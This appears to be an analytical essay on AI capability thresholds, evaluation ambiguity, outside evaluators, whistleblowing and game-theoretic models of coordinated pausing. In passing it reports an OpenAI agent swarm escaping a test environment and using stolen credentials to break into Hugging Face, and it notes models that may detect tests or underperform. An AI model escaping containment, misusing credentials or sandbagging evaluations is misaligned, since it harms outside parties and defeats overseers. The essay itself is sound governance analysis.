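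The evidence for this comes from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Participants filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room while smoke came in through a wall vent. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. Others sat with two confederates of the experimenters, who glanced at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires, and only 10% reported it. In groups of three genuine participants, somebody reported the smoke in only three of eight groups, even though it eventually filled the room, according to a psychology course text at CNM, a community college in New Mexico. If each member had been as likely to report it as a person alone, somebody would have done so in about 98% of groups.

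Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Each person is worried but tries to look calm, sees that the others look calm, and concludes that the others aren't worried. Yudkowsky thinks they are mainly afraid of looking foolish. An alarm removes that fear by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for getting up.

A Macmillan textbook puts more weight on a different explanation, that when a situation is unclear, people treat the calm of others as evidence that there is no danger. The difference matters for designing warnings, because better evidence will move people who have concluded that the smoke is harmless, but may not do much for people who are embarrassed to react and need permission. The smoke experiment can't separate the two explanations. A 2011 review of more than 105 studies found that people were generally less likely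 to help when others were present, but that the difference was smaller when the need for help was obvious. That suggests clear evidence does matter, though it is also less embarrassing to react to an obvious emergency.

A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay gave a third reason why people obey fire alarms, which is that schools have drilled them to do so since childhood. On this view, the rehearsed response matters more than the sound of the bell. Capability thresholds are meant to work similarly, by settling beforehand which result counts as an alarm and what people should do when it comes.

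Yudkowsky predicted that no sign of approaching AGI would ever work as a fire alarm, because the smoke is "always going to be arguable". One reason is that an impressive result can always mean that the task was easier than people thought. Before a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, some people expected this to require real progress towards general intelligence, but the methods that worked were of little use for anything else. The first difficult-looking tasks that computers master will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated, so sceptics will often have a fair point when they play down the latest achievement.

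A capability threshold should be easier to judge than the approach of AGI, since it comes with tests and concerns one dangerous ability, such as helping a novice grow a virus. But the problem Yudkowsky described also affects narrow tests. If a model passes, either it has the dangerous ability or the test did not measure that ability well.

### Tests that don't settle the question

Anthropic ran into this problem in biology and called it a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution, starting with models released in May 2025. But its thresholds produced less consensus among companies and governments than it had hoped, and the ambiguity was one reason it rewrote its policy in February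 2026.

A company can add safeguards on suspicion alone, but it needs much stronger evidence to persuade a sceptical government or a competitor. Anthropic admitted that its uncertainty had made for "a weak external case". A threshold can therefore lead a company to add safeguards without serving as a fire alarm for anyone else.

A clear result might not have produced the consensus. Anthropic also blamed a political climate in which governments cared more about competitiveness and growth than about safety, and such governments might have ignored a clear result. Because the unclear results and the political climate coincided, we can't tell from Anthropic's experience how much each contributed.

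The ambiguity was worse with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*, a public report on the model's abilities and safety tests, also covered a threshold for automating AI research, which was roughly whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), a newsletter, quotes the card as saying that the model had "saturated" most of the automated tests, meaning that it scored so high that they no longer provided useful evidence for ruling the ability out.

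Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*, an outside assessment of the company's risk report, found that this decision rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. According to a LessWrong commenter who had read the system card, the survey asked whether the model was likely to be able to replace an entry-level worker within three months. Eleven said no and five said probably or yes. Anthropic then questioned only those five again.

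Surveying the people who work with a model every day makes a poor alarm, although it is sensible to ask them and they may well know more than any benchmark can show. The respondents work for the company whose plans depend on the answer, and outsiders cannot repeat the survey. If the commenter's account is right, the follow-up could only turn yeses into noes, because the eleven who had said no were not interviewed again. Estimates inside the company of how much the model raised productivity also varied widely, from 30% to 700% with a median of 100%, according to the passage that The Memo quotes.

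*Claude Opus 4.6*, a critical essay on LessWrong, argued that when a model passes every test for an ability, the developer should either presume that the model has the ability or admit that it needed better tests. This is close to Karnofsky's proposal that a developer should act as though a model has a dangerous ability once it passes the hardest test anyone can run. Anthropic did part of this for Claude Opus 4.6. It prepared a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work, in line with what its policy required at the threshold, but maintained that the model had not reached that threshold.

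A low score isn't fully reassuring either, because a model may recognise that it is being tested or perform below its real ability.

By May 2026 Anthropic was also reporting comparisons between models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 found overall that the model did not go beyond the company's most capable one. That is easier to establish than whether a model has reached a fixed level of danger, and it may be all that a decision about one release requires. But any conclusion about the new model's danger then depends on the assessment of the most capable model. If that assessment was doubtful, so are the conclusions about every later model that the company compares with it.

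### What happens when people ignore the line?

In the LessWrong post *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* (2026), David Manheim says he thinks the whole approach of setting red lines for AI has already failed. People who proposed red lines assumed that a dangerous ability would appear, everyone would notice, and something would change. He thinks that instead the ability appears, companies deploy it, and people then argue about definitions.

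The post gives several examples. Some early proposals would have kept AI systems from acting independently online, and companies now sell that ability as the product. Self-replication was another popular red line, but when researchers reported in a much-discussed paper that AI systems could copy themselves, the debate turned to whether the experiment counted. Several developers set thresholds for both chemical and biological weapons, but Manheim quotes Anthropic as saying it focuses mainly on biological risks. OpenAI, also quoted in the post, treated a new product as highly capable in biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

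In the comments on the post, Manheim argued that every line people draw and then ignore makes the next one less useful. If an attack with an AI-designed chemical weapon killed dozens of people, the public might see it as one more crossed line, though it ought to be impossible to dismiss. Manheim objects only to drawing more red lines that nobody will enforce.

The main reply apparently came from Karl von Wendt, whose earlier writing on red lines the post had cited. Von Wendt agreed that enforcement was the greatest need, but thought that giving up on red lines would solve nothing, just as a murder doesn't make criminal law unnecessary. Von Wendt argued that when a company ignores or redraws its line, that "is itself a signal". Von Wendt also thought the post used "red line in a different sense. For von Wendt, a red line is a rule about what people may do, so a company crosses it by releasing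 an unsafe model, whether or not a disaster follows. But von Wendt conceded that people could grow numb if they drew too many lines and ignored them all.

The two arguments concern different audiences. Manheim is probably right that the public, which has limited attention, will get used to repeated alarms, even though some of them may have been true. An overseer who keeps records is in a better position. When a company makes a dated public promise, anyone can easily compare what it said it would do with what it did, and the overseer can use a broken promise to judge how far to trust the next one. This helps only if such an overseer exists and the threshold was definite enough for people to agree that the company crossed it.

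Many of the lines in Manheim's post were less definite. One commenter denied that AI had crossed the chemical line, arguing that advice cannot replace controlled ingredients, special equipment and practical skill. The commenter pointed out that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made nerve gas in the 1990s, had spent about $30 million on its plant. Another participant answered that the equipment would cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The first replied that so little money would buy enough for an assassination but not a massacre, and the two did not reach agreement.

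### Who would raise the alarm?

An outside evaluator could help with both the vague tests and the developer's conflict of interest. METR drew public attention to the survey of 16 employees, a detail that a developer might prefer to leave in a long document. METR could also compare Anthropic's judgement with its own measurements of the software tasks that Claude models can complete. But an evaluator needs the company's permission to examine an unreleased model or to see how the company uses its models internally.

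OpenAI gave such permission after a serious incident in summer 2026. In July it disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that staff from METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research group, then worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. METR published a detailed report in late August, based on the material it could see.

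This was far more access than outsiders usually get, and one of the OpenAI employees involved credited METR with revealing the scale of the incident. But the access came only after the agents had broken into another company, and OpenAI decided how much to show. Such an evaluator has a reason to be tactful, because a company that dislikes one report needn't invite the same people back. In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, METR may share the public's interests while facing a penalty for candour. Its reports can still be reliable, but outsiders have some reason to wonder what a less dependent evaluator would have added.

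Anthropic's new policy provides for outside reviewers who will see its risk reports with few or no redactions and publish their criticisms. Anthropic will choose the reviewers, who must know the field and have no major conflicts of interest. When it announced the policy in February 2026, none of its models yet required a review, although it was already running trials. OpenAI has also promised to place outside assessors inside the company. These arrangements would bring the evaluators closer to a police patrol, since they would look at the evidence regularly instead of waiting for a complaint. Unlike a patrol, however, they would need an invitation from the companies they watch.

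Rival companies could also raise alarms. Like an electoral challenger, a competitor has the skill to find a model's faults and something to gain by publicising them, and Lupia and McCubbins recommend setting informants against one another for this reason. Once a model is on sale, competitors can test it and others can repeat the tests, so a false accusation would be fairly easy to expose. But competitors can't test a model that its developer uses only internally, and they have little reason to object to a practice they share.

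Employees know the most about what their company is doing. Cameron and Gordon describe a parallel in the American courts, where three judges usually hear an appeal together. The Supreme Court can't read every case closely, but a judge who agrees with its approach and sees the other two departing from it can alert the Court by writing a dissent. An employee who takes the company's published thresholds seriously could alert a regulator or the public in the same way, but unlike the judge, the employee could be fired for it.

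People who speak out at AI companies have often lost money by doing so. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise the company. Two other safety researchers had reportedly lost their jobs there over alleged leaks. By Lupia and McCubbins's reasoning, such losses make a warning more believable, since few people would give up so much money to say something they did not think was true. But they also make warnings rarer. A system that relies only on people willing to sacrifice their careers will miss the many smaller concerns that might have revealed a problem early.

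In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the two sides disagree about why. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. In its full statement, published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that the breach went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. It did not specify what they had done, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

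The researchers believe OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its interests. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak's account of a meeting at which the company gave only one reason, how Korbak had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Balesni reported a similar complaint about talking too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni took it as an accusation of leaking company secrets and denied leaking any. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three said they feared that how the company had talked about the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

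Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee could mishandle them while sincerely trying to make AI safer. OpenAI may also be telling the truth about a further breach that it won't describe. But a company that wanted to punish people for being too open with an evaluator could give the same explanation. The dispute would be easier to settle if an independent party could examine the evidence and publish a finding.

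The effect on other employees depends less on the company's motive than on what they think will happen to them. They know that three colleagues who worked closely with outside safety groups lost their jobs, and that the public explanation doesn't make clear which conversations are safe. Wang concluded that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders "could be next, without being told why". A careful employee might tell evaluators less, even if OpenAI dismissed the three for an unrelated reason.

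Whistleblower protection is supposed to reduce this fear by removing the penalty for speaking, which makes alarms rarer, while keeping the penalty for lying, which makes them more believable. For this to work, employees have to know in advance what they may disclose and to whom. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. The OpenAI dispute, however, concerned the everyday exchange of technical information with a private evaluator, in which an employee may not yet know whether there is anything to report.

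In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observed that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, while people inside the company said nothing in public. Their silence is hard to interpret because colleagues who knew of a serious breach might be unable to discuss it, and those who thought the dismissals unjust might be afraid to say so.

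## When can a threshold change behaviour without a penalty?

Suppose everyone knows that a model has reached its developer's threshold and that the promised safeguards aren't ready. Does the developer have any reason to wait if nobody will punish it for releasing the model?

The inequality in the first section left out the harm that a reckless release might do to the developer itself. Call the expected value of that harm *H*. A developer that looks only to its own interests will release the model when

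*G* − *H* > *p* × *q* × *C*.

The left side is the gain from the release, *G*, minus the developer's own share of the expected harm, *H*. The right side is still the expected penalty. Without a penalty, the developer releases the model whenever *G* is greater than *H*. A threshold can still change the decision if it raises the developer's estimate of *H* or reduces *G*. Disapproval from customers, employees and investors is a borderline case, because it works as a penalty only if the developer expects it.

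### Learning about the danger

In the first section's hypothetical case, an early release was worth $200 million. Suppose a disaster involving the model would cost the company $5 billion in lawsuits and lost business, and the company puts the chance of one at 1% before testing. Its own expected loss is $50 million, so it releases the model. If a test raises its estimate to 5%, the expected loss becomes $250 million and the company holds the model back, though nobody has threatened it with a penalty. The threshold helps by making sure that somebody runs the test before the release.

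This kind of self-restraint falls well short of what the public would want, because the company counts only its own losses and goes ahead at any risk below 4%. If the disaster did $100 billion of damage, Karnofsky's benchmark for a catastrophe, a 3% risk would mean expected damage of $3 billion, nearly all of it to other people. Better information doesn't make the company count the harm to others. A test must also be convincing to move an estimate from 1% to 5%, and a developer with results as ambiguous as Anthropic's in biology can keep its original estimate.

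### What can words convey when they cost nothing?

A developer can also tell others what it has learned. Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that require no sacrifice, bind nobody and can't be checked, and much of what a company publishes about its own unreleased models comes close to this. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such statements can still carry information, because people act on what they hear and a speaker who would suffer from the listener's mistake has a reason to be truthful.

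Their example is Sally, a job applicant who knows how able she is. If high ability would leave her bored in an easy job and low ability would leave her overwhelmed in a demanding one, she will tell the employer the truth, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, the employer can learn nothing from what she says about her ability.

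Most speakers are somewhere between these cases. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker whose interests partly conflict with the listener's can still convey something, but only by being vague. The speaker reports which of several broad ranges the truth lies in, and under the paper's assumptions the listener can learn more when the two have more similar interests.

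A made-up example shows why vagueness helps. A model's danger lies between 0 and 100, and the government considers every level equally likely. The government wants safeguards that match the danger. The developer wants them 10 points weaker, but no weaker than that, because it would share in any damage. If the government took exact figures at face value, the developer would report a danger of 70 as 60. The government would learn to add 10, the developer would then subtract another 10, and exact figures would soon be useless.

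If the developer can instead say only "low" or "high", with the line at 70, the government sets safeguards at 35 for "low", the middle of that range, and at 85 for "high". A developer whose model is at 80 would like safeguards of 70. It tells the truth and gets 85, because lying would get it 35, which is much further from what it wants. With this 10-point gap between what the two sides want, the developer can credibly report at most two levels. If it wanted safeguards at least 25 points weaker than the government does, it couldn't credibly report anything.

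A capability threshold has the advantage of requiring a two-level answer of this kind. But in the example, the line has to be at 70 rather than 50 for the developer to stay honest, so "low" includes some fairly dangerous models. The more the developer's interests differ from the public's, the higher the line has to be, and the less reassuring it should be to hear that a model is below it.

### Promises that cost something to break

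A threshold is also a promise about what the company will do, and Farrell and Rabin have two tests for promises. A promise is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. If a woman wants a friend to join her for dinner and tells him which restaurant she will be at, her promise passes both tests. Once he believes her, he will go there, so she has a reason to go too, and she would gain nothing by sending him to the wrong place.

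A company's public promise to pause at a threshold is credible only if breaking it would hurt the company. The company wants people to believe the promise whether or not it intends to pause, because their trust is good for business and may delay regulation. Their belief also gives the company no new reason to pause.

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down pays an audience cost, a loss of support at home that grows as the public confrontation goes on. Because of this cost, each side can learn what the other really prefers. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compares two ways to convince a rival. Leaders can tie their hands, for example with a military tripwire or a public commitment, or they can sink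 costs by paying for something now, such as mobilising troops. Leaders in the model never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders sometimes bluff, which the model can't explain.

An AI company ties its hands if it writes a threshold into customer contracts, or if its chief executive stakes their reputation on it. It sinks costs if it buys expensive security before any model needs it. The purchase suggests that the company takes the danger seriously, but the money is gone whether or not it later keeps its word. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds "reducible" costs, which the sender pays at the start but can partly recover by following through. This type may suit AI better. Safeguards built early are an example, because they are useful mainly to a company that intends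 to apply them. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs could make a signal more credible even when they were low, whereas the other types worked when the costs were high.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments to test whether audiences punish broken promises. Respondents disapproved more of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who had stayed out from the start. The effect appeared under a wide range of conditions and grew with the level of escalation.

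The effect is harder to find outside surveys. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, studied crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any sign of it. Leaders usually kept their threats vague, so they could claim that the opponent had not done what they had warned against. The public cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it was consistent. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed a hard line punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat.

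Leaders who fear audience costs will avoid situations where they might incur them, so a historian could find few examples even if the fear were strong. Kurizaki and Whang (2015), in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, used a statistical model to allow for this. They estimated that leaders of various kinds of regime face audience costs, and that democratic leaders face larger ones. This is a fair answer to the argument that audience costs must be rare because historians seldom see them. It does less to answer the objection that publics care more about a policy's substance than about consistency, which is more troubling for AI. A company that breaks its promise to release a better model is giving most of its customers what they want. If those customers behave like Snyder and Borghard's publics, they will forgive the inconsistency.

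### Staff, investors and laws that don't exist yet

Employees are a more promising audience than customers. Some of them joined because of the company's promises, they can see more of what it does, and the best researchers are hard to replace. A company that expects resignations will count them against the gain from a release. However, employees often own shares, which rise in value when the company releases a successful product.

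But investors might withdraw money from a developer that promises to pause. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett from the research centre GovAI, discusses this risk and argues that if all the leading developers made the same promise, investors might have to accept it or put up with lower returns from weaker companies. This wouldn't protect a developer that made the promise alone.

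A company might also hold back for fear of provoking new laws. Suppose a reckless release would raise the chance of a strict law by five percentage points, and the law would cost the company $2 billion. The expected cost is $100 million, half the value of the release in the earlier example. But the law would apply to the whole industry, so a company that holds back gives up all of its own gain to protect its competitors as well, and a reckless competitor may provoke the law anyway. Companies can also lobby to weaken any such law.

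### Two developers

The gain from releasing a model depends on what competitors do. Suppose two developers have both reached a threshold, and each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pause or deploy. Each cell of the table gives Developer A's payoff first and Developer B's second.

| | B pauses | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A deploys | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

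Both developers do best if both pause, but a developer that pauses alone gets nothing. Let *r* be A's estimate of the chance that B will pause. If A pauses, its expected payoff is 4*r*. If A deploys, its expected payoff is 3*r* + 2(1 − *r*), which is 2 + *r*. Pausing is better for A when 4*r* > 2 + *r*, which means *r* is more than two-thirds.

If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will pause, it expects a payoff of 2 from pausing and 2.5 from deploying, so it deploys. If a public threshold raises that estimate to 75%, A expects 3 from pausing and 2.75 from deploying, so it pauses. This is an assurance game, and a threshold can work here without a penalty because each developer would pause if it were confident enough that the other would too.

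If the payoff for deploying alone rises from 3 to 5, deploying gives A an expected 5*r* + 2(1 − *r*), or 2 + 3*r*, which is more than 4*r* at every value of *r* up to 1. Confidence in the rival no longer helps, because A deploys even if it is certain that B will pause. B reasons the same way, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both deploy and get 2 when they could have both paused and got 4.

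An expected penalty *f* lowers the payoff for deploying by that amount, so pausing becomes better when *r* > 2 − *f*. Once *f* is above 1, neither developer wants to deploy if it is sure that the other will pause, so joint restraint is stable. At 1.5, each needs to think it more than 50% likely that the other will pause. Above 2, pausing is best whatever the other does. A penalty between 1 and 2 therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game, in which a credible public threshold can give each developer enough confidence that the other will pause.

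Much therefore depends on whether a lone deployer's payoff is equivalent to 3 or 5. The lower figure is plausible if a dangerous release would bring disaster or a backlash on the company responsible, and the higher one if the company would capture the market. Opinions within the industry vary. Karnofsky's view that some companies would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity implies that they expect a payoff of 5. One such company is enough to prevent mutual restraint, because the others will expect it to deploy. Anthropic's current framework makes some commitments depend on what competitors do, which makes sense in an assurance game but can't by itself resolve a prisoner's dilemma.

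### Do people keep such promises in experiments?

Even in the assurance game, B has reason to distrust an announcement from A that it will pause. A wants B to pause whatever A intends to do, because B's pause raises A's payoff from 0 to 4 if A pauses and from 2 to 3 if A deploys. A would therefore announce a pause either way. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that B learns nothing from such an announcement and should ignore it. Farrell and Rabin accepted his reasoning but suspected that talk would still help a good deal.

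Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with 252 people in Barcelona, mostly students, who played ten rounds for money with changing partners. In one version of the game, cooperating paid if the partner was more than two-thirds likely to cooperate, as in the example above. Without communication, both players cooperated 21% of the time. When one of them could first send a note saying what they intended to do, both cooperated 84% of the time. Messages had little effect in a prisoner's dilemma that Charness also ran, where 79% of them promised cooperation but only 12% of the senders who made that promise kept it.

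When senders had to choose their move before writing the message, the results were much closer to those without communication. By analogy, a threshold that a company publishes years before it has a model to release may be more informative than an assurance it gives once it has set a launch date.

An earlier experiment was less encouraging. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) tested 160 people in Manchester. Half played without communication, and the other half first announced their intentions to each other simultaneously by computer. In a game to which Aumann's argument applied, communication raised joint cooperation only from 5.5% to 18.5%, and people who announced that they would cooperate did so 45% of the time. With slightly different payoffs, so that a player who chose the safe option no longer cared what the other did, communication raised joint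 cooperation from 2% to 70%.

Cooperation was riskier in the Manchester game than in Charness's two-thirds version, since it paid only if the partner was at least seven-eighths likely to cooperate. But that can't be the whole explanation, because both players cooperated 86% of the time in another of Charness's versions with the same seven-eighths requirement. The handwritten slips may have felt more like a promise, or two simultaneous announcements may persuade less than one, but neither experiment can settle this. Students playing for small sums also have less reason to break their word than companies competing for billions.

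Companies can also judge one another by their past behaviour. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared messages with information about a partner's previous move in an experiment, and found that the information worked better where messages shouldn't be credible. A developer that has visibly held back a profitable model at an earlier threshold gives its rivals a better reason to raise *r* than one that has only published a policy.

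### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A well-understood danger can change the payoffs enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The best evidence comes from research on climate change, where "threshold" means a physical tipping point. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports experiments in which fear of crossing a tipping point made cooperation almost certain, because any player whose defection would cause the disaster would also suffer from it. Players still cooperated when they were unsure how bad the damage would be, but cooperation broke down when they were unsure where the tipping point was, since each could then hope that a little less effort would do no harm.

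Groups can still cooperate when a threshold is slightly uncertain. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed only if the uncertainty was below a certain level, and their experiment strongly supported this. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, all groups succeeded when they knew the exact threshold. Uncertainty generally hurt them, most of all when they didn't know the odds, but it helped if members signalled early that they were willing to contribute.

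AI developers are in the worst of these positions because they don't know what level of ability would lead to a catastrophe, or the odds that any particular level would. A company can publish an exact passing score for a biology test, but its rivals may still doubt that the danger starts there. AI is also harder than climate change because a single developer that ignores a real danger might cause the catastrophe alone. Emissions add up across countries, so one country's defection may not matter much.

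### Is it better to catch more offenders or to punish them harder?

In the two-developer game, a 50% chance of losing 3 deters as well as a 15% chance of losing 10, because the expected penalty is 1.5 in both cases.

Criminologists find that people don't treat such combinations of certainty and severity as equal. Nagin's review of the evidence, *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of being caught, not the severity of the punishment, is mainly what deters crime. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the National Institute of Justice's summary of Nagin's work for American policymakers, argues for policing that makes offenders think they will be caught. The institute says elsewhere that even draconian punishment is ineffective if criminals see only a slim chance of detection. Durlauf and Nagin held the expected sentence constant and asked how policy should divide it between the chance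 of arrest and the length of imprisonment.

This research is about individuals facing prison, many of whom act on impulse. A large company takes months to plan a release and employs lawyers to work out the risks, so the severity of a penalty should matter more to it than Nagin's findings suggest.

Even so, severity has limits besides the size of a company's assets. The executives who approve a release may have left before any fine arrives. A regulator may also hesitate to impose a penalty that would ruin a major employer, in which case raising *C* lowers *q*. It is therefore probably safer to rely on frequent inspections with substantial penalties than on a tiny chance of an enormous penalty, whatever fines the law now sets.

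One part of Nagin's conclusion doesn't carry over to voluntary thresholds. Being arrested is unpleasant in itself for a burglar, but a developer caught ignoring a voluntary threshold faces consequences only if other people choose to act.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett's proposal was meant to give developers both the confidence and the penalties that these games require. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying that model and similar ones, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would hear of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. During the pause, the developer would contain the model, find out why it had failed and add safeguards. Nobody would resume until the work met an agreed safety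 standard.

They described four versions, which differ mainly in who checks and who can punish.

| Version | Who checks | What enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, though employees may blow the whistle | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | Penalties in a contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | A shared outside auditor | Agreements with the auditor | The auditor |
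| Legal requirement | A regulator | Fines | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett preferred every other version to voluntary pausing, which they thought was useful only until something stronger became possible. In the example, voluntary pausing can work if a lone deployer gets 3 but not if it gets 5. A contract adds a penalty, but courts seldom force a company to do what it promised, so a developer can deploy the model and pay the damages. Alaga and Schuett therefore proposed making the damages very large and tying them to revenue. That would work if developers signed the contract, but Alaga and Schuett doubted they would.

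Alaga and Schuett were most hopeful about the mutual auditor, which they considered desirable and reasonably likely to happen. Its main advantage in an assurance game is that it raises *r*, because each developer knows that the same auditor has applied the same test to the others and sent them the same notice. But a company would have to trust the auditor's judgement about a pause that could cost it billions of dollars. In the long run they wanted pausing to be a legal duty, though they warned that laws take time, that companies lobby to weaken them, and that governments may prefer regulators who don't enforce them.

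Competition law is the most serious practical obstacle. The European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Two rivals that agree to hold back products look much like a cartel. Farrell and Rabin use a cartel to illustrate the same kind of game, with one firm telling another, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Regulators forbid such talk because it might lead competitors to hold back, and it appeals to people who want AI companies to pause for the same reason.

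Alaga and Schuett suggested several ways to reduce the risk of breaking competition law. Developers could make their commitments separately, without discussing them. They could warn one another about a dangerous capability without mentioning any plan to pause, or leave the warning to an auditor. Alaga and Schuett also advised them to consult the authorities first, and to avoid exchanging commercial secrets, retaliating against companies that stay out, or profiting from restrictions on price or output. American courts may not accept public safety as a defence for a scheme that they find harms competition. These precautions reduce the legal risk but weaken the scheme, because developers who can't discuss their plans will find it harder to reassure one another. Governments have exempted other industries from competition law for important public purposes, and a similar exemption would let AI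 developers discuss their plans without that risk.

The scheme also gives companies new reasons to cheat. A leader could declare a false alarm to stop its rivals from catching up, and a company that had fallen behind might do so to stop the leader. Alaga and Schuett would rely on transparent tests and whistleblowers to expose false alarms. Developers could also train their models to pass the tests without making them safer. Keeping the questions secret and changing them often would make this harder. If developers kept improving their methods during a pause, their models' abilities might jump when it ended, so the pause would have to cover research as well as releases.

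A pause by American companies might also help Chinese ones. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought this fear was exaggerated, because pauses would be short, American export controls limited China's supply of advanced chips, and Chinese firms feared trouble with their own government if they built powerful language models. Their argument is much weaker now, because by late 2026 the best downloadable models were Chinese and only some months behind the leading models. A pause of a few months could now erase most of an American company's lead, which pushes the payoff for deploying alone towards 5.

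Finally, rivals need to know that a developer has really stopped, and that the model it releases is the one that passed the test. When Alaga and Schuett wrote, OpenAI had already released a different version of GPT-4 from the one that outside evaluators examined. An auditor could give both versions of a model the same secret questions and compare the answers. It could also compute a hash of the tested model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and ask the company that supplies the computers to confirm that the released model's hash matches. Developers keep updating models after release, so they might have to repeat the tests before each change.

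Checking that training has stopped is harder, because training happens on private computers. Alaga and Schuett proposed letting auditors read documents and interview staff. They also suggested that cloud companies could write pauses into their terms of service and cut off computing power during a pause. A cloud cutoff would not stop a developer that owns its data centres.

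## What have AI developers promised to do at their thresholds, and how freely can they change it?

A developer that pauses in the hope that its rivals will do the same needs to know what they have promised and whether those promises will still hold when it pauses. Companies made the broadest promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each signatory agreed to set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below them. The promise made no exception for a company whose rivals carried on. But the signatories named no one to judge compliance and set no penalty for breaking the promise. Each company also chose its own thresholds, so it could keep to the wording by moving one. The terms that companies apply in practice are in their own frameworks.

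### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before its models needed them. Version 2.2, from 2025, still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

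Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed exceptions from the start. The 2023 version limited them to an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, added a broader exception. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would then also press the US government to regulate.

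Anthropic also loosened smaller terms. The original policy required tests every three months. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had finished one round three days late, and version 2.0 extended the interval to six months because, the company argued, rushing made the tests worse. The same version turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint", which led to more testing instead of automatically stricter safeguards. In March 2025, the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, when it first applied its third level of safeguards (ASL-3), it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that those safeguards had to stop.

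Anthropic explained each change, and several of the explanations are reasonable. For example, it argued that a jailbreak was more likely than theft by an employee to give many people access to an unguarded model. It also added thresholds, including one for AI research. Still, before the major rewrite in February 2026, the company had made its rules easier to meet several times without formally breaking its promise to pause.

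Version 3.0 removed the promise. It also removed the threshold that Anthropic was having the most trouble with, which was the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher, along with a promise to develop a case explaining how the company had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do that work, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out.

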